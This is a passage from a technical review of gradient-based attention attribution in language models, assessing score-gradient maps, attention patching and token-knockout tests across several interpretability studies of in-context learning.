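| Country–capital | 1 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Country–capital | 5 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Person–sport | 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Person–sport | 5 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

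With five demonstrations, the map beat causal mediation on all six tasks in Katz and Wolf's main results. In their appendix, causal mediation scored higher on at least five of the nine few-shot tasks, though only by 0.01 to 0.04.

With one demonstration, causal mediation led on four of the six main tasks. Katz and Wolf conclude that the map is competitive when the model can do the task. A likely reason is that causal mediation keeps the sign of a head's effect, which a norm discards. When a model often answers wrongly, some of its heads are probably pushing it towards those answers. Causal mediation can leave these heads until last, but a ranking by norm may restore them early. The gap was widest when GPT2-xl had to name capitals from a plain sentence with no demonstrations, where causal mediation scored 0.61 and the map 0.07.

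Computing the map for 25 examples in GPT2-xl takes 25 forward and 25 backward passes, while causal mediation takes 30,000 forward passes.

### How much the order of layers explains

Katz and Wolf also restored heads layer by layer, without using any information about the task. When they started from the last layer, GPT2-xl scored 0.24 on antonyms and 0.34 on person–sport with five demonstrations. The person–sport score equals that of causal mediation. On both tasks, this rule's gain over the random order is roughly 60% of the map's gain.

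The rule also works well on person–sport in two of the other models. It scored 0.47 in GPT-j, where the map scored 0.66, and 0.52 in Llama2-7B, where the map scored 0.64. But in OPT-1.3B it scored 0.20, below the random order's 0.27, while the map scored 0.49. The map's success in that model therefore can't come from a general preference for late layers.

The same is true of some tasks in every model. When the models had to pick the animal out of three words, with five demonstrations, restoring the last layers first was no better than a random order in any of the four models, while the map beat the random order by 0.14 to 0.17. The map therefore contains information beyond a head's depth, but the scores on tasks like antonyms exaggerate how much. Ranking heads only against others in the same layer would give a better estimate.

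### Weak baselines

The order in which heads are restored makes the attention baseline look worse than it needs to. In their main results, Katz and Wolf restore the heads with the largest attention norms first, which usually does worse than a random order. Restoring the smallest first raises the score on antonyms in GPT2-xl from 0.05 to 0.15, and also helps on most few-shot tasks in the other models.

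The way the norm is calculated may explain this ranking. If the norm is the square root of the sum of squared attention weights, it is largest when every position puts all its attention on one token. For a 30-token prompt, a head that does this has a norm of 5.5, compared with 2.0 for a head that spreads its attention evenly. Heads that attend almost entirely to the attention sink would therefore rank first, even though they may contribute very little.

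The table below compares the stronger baselines on the country–capital task with ten demonstrations.

| Model | Random | Last layers first | Smallest attention norm first | Causal mediation | Score-gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| GPT-j | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

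The map leads in three of the four models, but in Llama2-7B it leads the best alternative by much less than it leads causal mediation. With five demonstrations, the reversed attention ranking is even slightly ahead in that model, at 0.58 to 0.56. Katz and Wolf note that the map is more dominant in larger models such as Llama2-7B. This is partly because causal mediation does badly there, often worse than a random order.

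Reversing the order doesn't always raise causal mediation's score. When Llama2-7B had to name the city where a company is headquartered, without demonstrations, causal mediation scored 0.03 in both directions, compared with 0.17 for a random order. This could happen if both ends of the ranking contain heads the network can't work without, because either direction would then leave some of them until last.

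Katz and Wolf also tried the version of causal mediation that Todd and colleagues used when they introduced function vectors. It uses a head's average output over other examples instead of zero. In GPT2-xl with five demonstrations, it scored below the random order in both directions on most few-shot tasks. It could still be picking the right heads, because function-vector heads may receive little useful input when nearly every other head is off. The experiment gives higher scores to orders that quickly rebuild a working network, which is different from finding the heads that specialise in a task.

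The reverse test of the map provides limited evidence because a low score is easy to get. Restoring the heads with the smallest maps first should give a low score, and it gave 0.02 on antonyms in GPT2-xl. But restoring the first layers first also gave only 0.06.

More importantly, none of the baselines uses gradients. The head-importance score of Michel, Levy and Neubig, which sums the products $a\,g$, comes from the same backward pass and would have been a natural comparison. Katz and Wolf acknowledge that other gradient methods might do as well or better, and describe the experiment as a proof of concept on simple tasks. The experiment supports using gradients to rank heads, but it doesn't show that the score gradient is the right one to use.

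### A ranking of heads ignores the tokens

Shuffling the entries within each map would leave every head's norm and rank unchanged, so the experiment would give the same result. It therefore can't show whether a large entry at "Madrid" means the model relied on "Madrid".

The ranking also comes from a different model than the one being tested. Katz and Wolf computed the maps with all heads working, then used them to choose the first few heads for a network with almost none. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), which is about removing unneeded heads, warns that gradients change as heads are removed, so importance scores become outdated unless one recomputes them at each step. Causal mediation has the same problem here. The maps' good scores are somewhat more impressive given this mismatch, though they are still evidence about heads rather than context tokens.

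### Adding the map to the model's attention

Katz and Wolf call their other experiment attention patching. They averaged each head's map over 25 training examples of a task, multiplied the average by −30, and added the result to the head's attention weights on new prompts. The multiplier is negative because the maps are gradients of a loss and the patch is meant to reduce that loss. They did not change the model's parameters. All prompts in a set had to have the same length and format so that each position played the same role in every map.

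The derivative is with respect to the scores, but the patch changes the weights, so it isn't obvious that it should help. For one row of one head, let $g_k$ be the weight gradients of the loss and $R_k$ the score gradients. Subtracting $\eta R_k$ from each weight, for a small $\eta$, changes the loss by approximately

$$-\eta \sum_k g_k R_k = -\eta \sum_k a_k\,(g_k - \bar g)^2 .$$

The sum on the right is the attention-weighted variance of the weight gradients, which can't be negative. A small enough patch made from a prompt's own map therefore lowers the loss unless all the attended positions have equal weight gradients. A large patch, or one made from a map averaged over other prompts, isn't guaranteed to lower the loss, so it's an empirical finding that the method often works.

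The table gives GPT2-xl's accuracy before and after patching. As a baseline, Katz and Wolf instead added averaged attention weights, with a multiplier of 1.

| Task | Demonstrations | Original | Averaged attention added | Averaged map added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Antonyms | 1 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Antonyms | 5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Capitalising a word | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
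| Middle word of three | 0 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Middle word of three | 10 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Next item in a sequence | 1 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The patch had similar effects on OPT-1.3B, raising its accuracy at capitalising a word without demonstrations from 0.01 to 0.78. It helped much less when the answer depended on knowledge that wasn't in the prompt. Both models stayed at zero at naming a landmark's country without demonstrations, and OPT-1.3B never got more than 4% of English–French translations right. Small differences mean little because the test sets seem to have been tiny. All the accuracies for the next-item task match multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each prompt counted for about three percentage points.

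The comparison with averaged attention favours the map in two ways. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so adding an averaged row makes the total two and can roughly double a head's output. This may be why the baseline fell from 0.97 to zero on the middle-word task. Adding a row of the map leaves the total unchanged, because each row sums to zero. The maps also contain information about the right answers, because Katz and Wolf computed them from a loss on 25 labelled examples. The averaged attention came from forward passes, which don't use the label of the question being asked.

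These labels also matter for the claim that patching can match few-shot prompting without demonstrations in the prompt, because the patch already draws on 25 examples, more than any of the prompts contained. In the middle-word task, the patch can also benefit from the answer always being in the same place.

### Steering towards an answer

GPT2-xl capitalised none of the words correctly before patching, so the map shows a way to get an answer that the model didn't produce, as with the target "Paris" in the earlier example. Katz and Wolf, however, take the results as confirmation that the map reflects the model's "desired attention".

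The patch can also produce attention weights that softmax could never produce. In the earlier three-position example, adding the score gradients of the answer's logit to the weights changes them from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.65, 0.52 and −0.17. The head's contribution rises from 1.7 to 2.51, although no division of attention among these tokens could raise it above 2. The excess comes from the negative weight, which subtracts the content of position 3 instead of ignoring it. Katz and Wolf's multiplier is large enough that this could happen. In GPT2-xl, it amounts to adding 3.75 times the score gradients, because their map includes a factor of 1/8.

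They claim little practical value for the method. It works only for a fixed prompt format, and ordinary training by gradient descent outperforms it. They used the same multiplier for every task and model, so tuning it might improve the results. The experiment is better evidence about the map than the ranking of heads in one respect, because it depends on where the entries are. Shuffling them would presumably ruin the patch. The positions evidently carry useful information about how to change the answer, even if they don't show how the model arrived at its original one.

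### Later uses of similar gradients

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of either experiment since Katz and Wolf presented their work at the NAACL conference in April 2025. *TensorLens* (2026), which analyses transformers through attention tensors, cites the paper. Two other studies from 2026 test closely related gradients by intervening on attention.

Wahba and colleagues used a centred score in models that describe pictures. For each generated word, they summed the positive values of $a\,(g-\bar g)$ over the parts of the image and divided by the attention left for all other tokens. This is the group knockout formula for a head with a linear readout, applied only to the image parts that support the word. They then blocked all the highest-scoring heads, 71 of 1,024 in one example, from attending to the image.

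Across six models and two sets of photographs, blocking the top-ranked heads lowered the log-probability of the word by 0.21 to 1.75. Blocking random sets of heads of the same size changed it by at most 0.04. Blocking the heads chosen by the best alternative ranking, which compares the sizes of the image and text gradients, had about two-thirds of the effect. The other rankings, including one by total attention to the image, produced at most 37% of the effect.

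This result comes from a joint intervention on the final prediction and is good evidence that centred gradients can find influential heads. The score also had a median rank correlation of at least 0.999 with exact knockouts, but that check used a logit computed at the head's own layer, which leaves out the response of later layers. Wahba and colleagues didn't include the uncentred product $a\,g$ in their comparison, so their results don't show how much the centring helps. They also didn't test few-shot prompts.

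Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, distinguish three things people may mean by a head's function: that the head attends to a particular token, that the model relies on this attention, or that the model might do better if the head attended to the token more. They study the third, which attention patching also exploits. In their main task, a model translates an English pronoun into German, and the correct gender depends on an earlier sentence.

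Researchers used weight gradients to rank pairs, each made up of an attention head and a link between two tokens, such as a pronoun and the noun it refers to. To check the ranking, they forced the head to give 99% of its attention to that link and measured the change in accuracy. They scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if all the pairs that clearly improve accuracy come first.

Average precision depended heavily on the choice of loss. In EuroLLM 1.7B, a small translation-capable model, it was 0.005 with the ordinary loss for the correct word and 0.54 with a loss that compares the correct word with wrong alternatives and counts only the cases the model gets wrong. The gap was similarly large for pronouns in three other models, but much smaller on a task about auxiliary verbs, at 0.36 against 0.48. Contrasting answers might therefore also improve score-gradient maps, although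 Maka and colleagues tested a different gradient and intervention.

For many heads that already attended strongly to a link, increasing that attention brought no improvement. In two such cases, reducing it did no clear harm either, which Maka and colleagues attribute to other heads performing the same function.

They also tracked the gradients of three heads while varying the attention to a link from 1% to 99%. The gradients changed steadily when averaged over the dataset, but for individual examples they rose and fell irregularly and even changed sign. Katz and Wolf averaged over 25 examples in both their experiments, which may have hidden this instability. A map of the tokens that matter in a single prompt has no other examples to average over.

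## Tests that look for the context tokens that matter

To check a map of a single prompt, researchers need an independent way of knowing which tokens matter. They can block or delete tokens and measure the effect on the answer, plant information that the model needs, or write demonstrations of which only one determines the task. The studies that have done this tested other gradients, such as the product $a\,g$ or the gradient at the input embeddings, so they provide only indirect evidence about score-gradient maps.

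### Blocking attention to parts of a prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, used a gradient map to form a hypothesis about few-shot classification, then tested it by blocking attention. They gave GPT2-XL prompts with one demonstration per class, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive". For each layer, they computed

$$I_{ij} = \Big|\sum_{h} a^{h}_{ij}\, g^{h}_{ij}\Big| ,$$

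where $h$ runs over the layer's heads and $g$ is the weight gradient of the loss. This is a product map, so it describes the value path and not the effect of shifting attention.

In the lower layers, the strongest attention connections were from label words like "Positive" to the text before them. In the upper layers, the strongest were from the final position to the label words. Wang and colleagues concluded that label words collect information from the demonstrations, and that the final position later retrieves it from the label words.

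To test the first half of this, they stopped the label words from attending to any earlier word, five layers at a time. This changed the predictions of GPT2-XL and GPT-J considerably in the first five layers but made almost no difference in the last five, which matches the map of where these connections matter. Isolating randomly chosen words instead also had little effect. This control matters because an isolated word loses access to the attention sink as well as to the demonstration, and losing the sink could disrupt the model whichever word is isolated.

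The second half has weaker support. In the upper layers, the final position's attention weights on the label words predicted which label the model would choose, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8 (chance is 0.5). But this result is a correlation, and the main experiments did not block these connections.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the demonstrations with a few of their internal vectors. With only the vectors at the label words and the formatting, GPT-J's accuracy was 55.6%, against 56.8% with the full demonstrations. When vectors from randomly chosen words replaced those at the label words, accuracy fell to 31.5%, but the best of 20 random sets reached 52.3%, so other positions can hold much of the same information. The label words weren't enough on their own, because without the formatting the model tended to continue with common words such as "the".

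This is consistent with Min and colleagues' finding that random labels barely reduce accuracy, because the vector at "Positive" contains more than the word itself.

Later work found that positions other than label words also have this role. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* divides the rest of each demonstration into template tokens (such as "Article:" and "Answer:"), stopwords (mainly punctuation and conjunctions) and content tokens (the remaining words). Without using gradients, the researchers let a model process a prompt with four demonstrations as usual, but prevented the new input from attending to some of these groups. The new input could always attend to the instruction and the label words. The table gives average accuracy on classification tasks, in percent.

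| Model | All visible | Content hidden | Stopwords hidden | Only template visible | Only content visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.1 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 34.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 67.3 | 37.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 71.4 | 39.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 49.5 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 47.9 |

Hiding the content tokens lowers performance by at most 3.8 points, even though they far outnumber the other tokens and contain nearly everything a human reader would look at. With the template alone, the model performs almost as well as with the full demonstrations.

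The effect of hiding only the template is less clear. The study reports that accuracy drops by 23 to 34 points, but for three of the five models, the accuracies on all four listed datasets are identical to those for hiding both the template and the stopwords. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the reported drops may actually come from hiding both.

Gemma 3 4B's accuracy was 81.4% with the template hidden and 86.0% with the stopwords hidden, but 18.0% with both hidden. Apparently, the model can use either group in place of the other.

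The content tokens still matter indirectly. When the researchers hid them from the new input, Llama 33B's accuracy was 80.1% and Llama 7B's was 72.8%. When they deleted them from the prompt, accuracy was 70.4% and 54.9%. The deleted words could no longer pass information to the template and stopword positions. This supports the idea in *Label Words are Anchors* that certain positions collect information from other tokens, and extends it to tokens with little meaning of their own. The label words always stayed visible, so the study can't show how they compare with the template.

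Deleting the template tokens everywhere reduced accuracy to zero, but it also removed the cue at the end of the prompt that a label should come next. Restoring that cue brought accuracy back. Replacing the template tokens with random strings better shows how much the template's wording matters. With the same random strings in every demonstration, Llama 33B's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 68.2%, and with different strings each time, it fell to 64.2%. Llama 7B was far more sensitive, dropping from 74.8% to 15.5% and 11.6%, respectively.

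### Planting the answer in the prompt

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues decided in advance which tokens should score high, rather than running blocking experiments to find out which ones matter. They took a long unrelated text, inserted a sentence giving "Yin" as the password to an invented place, and ended the prompt by asking for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they computed each attribution method's hit ratio, the share of its total score that falls on the system instruction, the inserted sentence and the question.

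They tested six methods:

- Gradient norm, the size of the gradient at a token's embedding.
- Input × gradient, which multiplies that gradient by the embedding.
- TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing random sets of tokens.
- TDD, which uses the model's output layer to follow how the predicted distribution changes from token to token.
- AtMan, which suppresses attention to a token and measures the effect.
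- AT2, the learned combination of attention weights by Cohen-Wang and colleagues.

One of their charts adds attention rollout, which explains the abstract's count of seven. They also introduced their own method, attention bias optimization (ABO).

The first two columns of numbers below are their hit ratios for Mistral 7B, in percent. The last two, calculated from the first two, are the average relevant token's score divided by the average irrelevant token's score.

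| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Contrast, 1,000 tokens | Contrast, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Input × gradient | 13.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| TDD | 13.3 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
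| ABO | 45.3 | 15.4 | 10.7 | 25.2 |

In prompts of 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods give over 90% of the total score to irrelevant tokens. Only about 72 tokens are relevant at either prompt length, so even equal scores would put 99.3% of the total on irrelevant tokens in the longer prompt. The hit ratio falls because thousands of tiny scores add up. The contrast between the average relevant token and the average irrelevant token was better in the longer prompt for every method, which counts against Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the methods break down in long prompts.

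The hit ratio is a reasonable test of what share of an answer comes from one document among many, because the small scores in the sum matter for that question. It is a poor test of whether a method can find the few tokens that matter. The order of the scores is more informative for that.

A second experiment in the same paper does test the order. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked tokens from long documents and measured how well models still answered questions about the documents. The accuracies in percent for Qwen3-14B were as follows.

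| Method | Half removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Gradient norm | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 |
| AT2 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| ABO | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 |

The gradient norm's hit ratio was barely better than that of equal scores. But it could identify half of a document to remove with almost no loss in performance, and it was clearly worse than AT2 only when very little text remained.

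The choice of relevant tokens is also debatable, because the system instruction counts as relevant even though the model could probably find the password without it. This would be a particular problem for score gradients. Their signed totals $S_t$ sum to zero over all tokens, so a hit ratio based on them is undefined. Taking absolute values would make the ratio computable, but a large entry for an attention sink at the start of the prompt would then count as a hit.

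In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025), Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues planted facts that contradict what a model learned in training. In one example, a document describes the boxer Mike Tyson as a firefighter. If the model then gives "firefighter" as his occupation, the answer almost certainly came from the document. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

Their attribution method, AttnLRP, divides the output among a model's components layer by layer, using a modified backward pass. This pass has special rules for operations such as normalisation, so the scores differ from plain gradients. They first compared each head's score when the model answered from a document with its score when it answered from memory, and picked the 100 heads that contributed most to answers from documents. In Llama 3.1, disabling the top 20 of these did about as much harm as disabling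 100 heads chosen by their attention weights, while disabling random heads did almost none.

For each head, they then added up the positive scores of its attention weights by the token receiving the attention, much like the column sums for score gradients. They called heads with high totals on the answer's tokens "retrieval heads". To check that these heads copy what they attend to, they inserted a poem's title into an unrelated biography and strengthened the heads' attention to it. The three models reproduced the title with 87 to 97% recall, compared with 4 to 16% when the researchers strengthened random heads.

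A weighted combination of the retrieval heads' attention maps could also locate where an answer came from. The highest-scoring position was correct in 97% of cases in Llama, 96% in Mistral and 84% in Gemma. AttnLRP scores for the input tokens did better, at 98%, 99% and 96%. These figures differ greatly from the hit ratios of the password test, partly because only the top token counts here, so small scores on other tokens don't lower the accuracy.

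The test is also fairly easy, since the answer appears word for word in the document and a simple text search would often find it. It is harder to tell whether an answer comes from the document at all, but a linear classifier based on the retrieval heads did this well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 to 0.98. This confirms that attention weights can be informative when one chooses the heads carefully. But in a few-shot prompt where the answer is "Ottawa", the word doesn't appear anywhere in the prompt, and no single position is the source of the answer.

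### A demonstration that settles the rule

Ye and colleagues built a test around the comparison of examples, which is closer to few-shot learning than copying is. In one of their tasks, a prompt might look like this:

```
aa → aaaa
hh → hhhh
vvv → vvvvv
i →
```

The first two lines fit both a rule that adds two letters and a rule that doubles the number of letters. The third line rules out doubling, so the answer is "iii". A good attribution method should give the third line one of the two highest scores, because the model needs it and at least one other line to infer the rule.

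They created five ambiguous tasks of this kind and one simple recall task, with 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations. They fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the tasks and analysed only correct answers. They scored each demonstration by adding up the scores of its tokens. With ten demonstrations, random guessing puts the decisive one in the top two 20% of the time.

The best method overall was input erasure, which knocks out a whole demonstration by blocking attention to it in every layer and measures the change in the answer's probability. Attention weights mostly failed. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm at the embeddings usually did best, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks.

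The comparison is somewhat unfair to integrated gradients. For erasure and the two simpler gradient methods, Ye and colleagues used the difference in probability between the right answer and the answer under the wrong rule, but for integrated gradients they used only the right answer's probability. They suggest a different explanation for its result, that a prompt halfway along the path no longer represents the same task, but both could contribute.

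All the methods struggled with three tasks. In one, the answer depended on either the verb or the type of object in a sentence; in another, on the tense or the first word; and in the third, on the presence of an adjective or the use of capitals. Gradient methods tended to do worse in larger models, though they held up or improved as the number of demonstrations grew. Asking the model to name the most informative example worked better in larger models and worse with more demonstrations.

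The letter task may overstate how well some methods work. Adding $m$ letters and multiplying the number of letters by $n$ give the same result only for an input of length $m/(n-1)$. All the ambiguous lines therefore have the same length, and only the decisive line differs. A method could pick out that line because it looks unusual, without tracking how the model uses it.

### Decisive tokens that a model does not need

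Erasure should have been nearly perfect in these tests, because the tasks have no unique solution without the decisive example. To find out why it wasn't, Ye and colleagues removed that example from the prompts given to Gemma-2 2B. For each correct rule, the table shows the model's accuracy without the decisive example and how often erasure ranked that example first in the original prompts, both in percent.

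| Task (first rule or second rule) | Accuracy, first rule correct | Accuracy, second rule correct | Decisive example ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position or odd one out | 98.0 | 0.5 | 56.0 |
| Add or multiply | 34.5 | 65.5 | 92.2 |
| Verb or object | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| Tense or first word | 98.0 | 2.0 | 50.0 |
| Adjective or capitals | 68.5 | 31.5 | 51.1 |

On the verb-or-object task, the model follows the verb by default. This default is correct in half the questions, and in those, erasing the decisive example changes nothing. Erasure can therefore identify the decisive example only in the other half, which matches the observed 50.3%. This explanation fits the adjective-or-capitals task less well, because the default there was much weaker and erasure still succeeded only about half the time.

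Deleting a logically decisive token can therefore leave the answer unchanged. The model still uses the example, because it follows the object rule when the example supports that rule and would almost never do so otherwise. Replacing an example that supports the verb rule with one that supports the object rule should thus change the answer, even though deleting the first example does not. If a gradient method gives the example a high score in such a case, the score may correctly reflect this sensitivity, and Ye and colleagues' erasure score would be the misleading one.

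In other cases, a model does fail to use a decisive word. Zhang and colleagues describe a problem about a class of 20 dancers in which 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. A DeepSeek model calculated 25% of all 20 students and concluded that 55% take hip-hop. When Zhang and colleagues raised the attention scores of the word "remaining", the model gave the correct answer, 60%. Because raising those scores corrected the answer, a score gradient for the correct answer would probably be positive at "remaining". It would highlight the word because the model had not used it properly.

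They report that such changes fixed 45 of 50 problems that the model had misread. This number needs some caution because they selected the problems and the words by hand and don't report a comparison with other words. Two of the six examples they print still have wrong answers after the supposed correction. In a problem about doorbells, the model answers 605 both before and after, although the correct answer is 175. In one about an annual salary, the new answer is $10,541.52, but the correct answer is $9,360.

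These cases affect the choice of ground truth for a gradient map, because logic and planted information establish what a model ought to use, while only an intervention can establish what it does use. A sensible procedure is to write prompts in which only some tokens should matter, then confirm with interventions that the model uses those tokens and not the others before scoring any map. Bakalova and colleagues' past-tense task comes close to this, because their replacements confirmed that the model treats ambiguous and informative verbs differently.

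### Score gradients against token knockouts

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between score-gradient maps and token knockouts on any model, including those from 2025 and 2026. Several studies include most of what such a comparison would need.

Wahba and colleagues come nearest in their choice of gradient, but they use score gradients only to select heads. They don't use them to draw their heatmaps, which they smooth with a median filter. To test the heatmaps, they replaced the highest-ranked parts of an image with an average colour and measured how much less likely the original words became. In Qwen3-VL-8B, their heatmaps scored 1.27 on captions from the COCO dataset, compared with 1.00 for a map based on the product of attention and gradient. On another set of photographs, the scores were 1.99 and 1.29. This comparison changes the heads, the gradient and the smoothing at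 once, so it doesn't show how well score gradients would do as a map. The tokens are also image patches, and neighbouring patches often show the same object.

ABO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, has a closer mathematical connection to score gradients than the paper mentions. It adds an adjustable number $\alpha_t$ to every attention score for token $t$, in all heads and layers, and minimises

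$$L(\alpha) = -\log p(y \mid \alpha) + \lambda \sum_t \sigma(\alpha_t) ,$$

where $y$ is the target answer, $\sigma$ the sigmoid function and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on high values. The adjusted numbers become the tokens' scores. If all of them are zero, the derivative of $\log p(y \mid \alpha)$ with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $S_t$, the signed sum of the score gradients in the token's column. These sums thus give the direction in which ABO would first move from an unmodified model, apart from the penalty.

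ABO's lead in the password and pruning tests therefore suggests that changes in attention scores contain useful information about individual tokens, even though they leave out the value path. But ABO starts from random values and takes 50 to 200 steps, recomputing every softmax at each step, so it can move beyond the flat region where a saturated head's gradient is close to zero. Its success doesn't show that the score gradient at the start would be enough.

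The penalty complicates the comparison further. Lowering all the $\alpha_t$ by the same amount always reduces the penalty without changing any attention weight, so the scores depend partly on when the optimisation stops. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that results vary between runs.

Other studies use the right intervention, removing parts of the context, but they use embedding gradients rather than score gradients. Liu and colleagues checked embedding gradients by removing tokens. Ye and colleagues computed both embedding gradients and knockouts of whole demonstrations for the same prompts, but compared each with the decisive example, not with each other. Their knockout scores could serve as the reference for testing score gradients on the same tasks.

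The missing experiment would need little compute. One forward and one backward pass give every $S_t$, and each knockout takes one more forward pass, whether it blocks a single token, all the demonstrated answers or all the separators.
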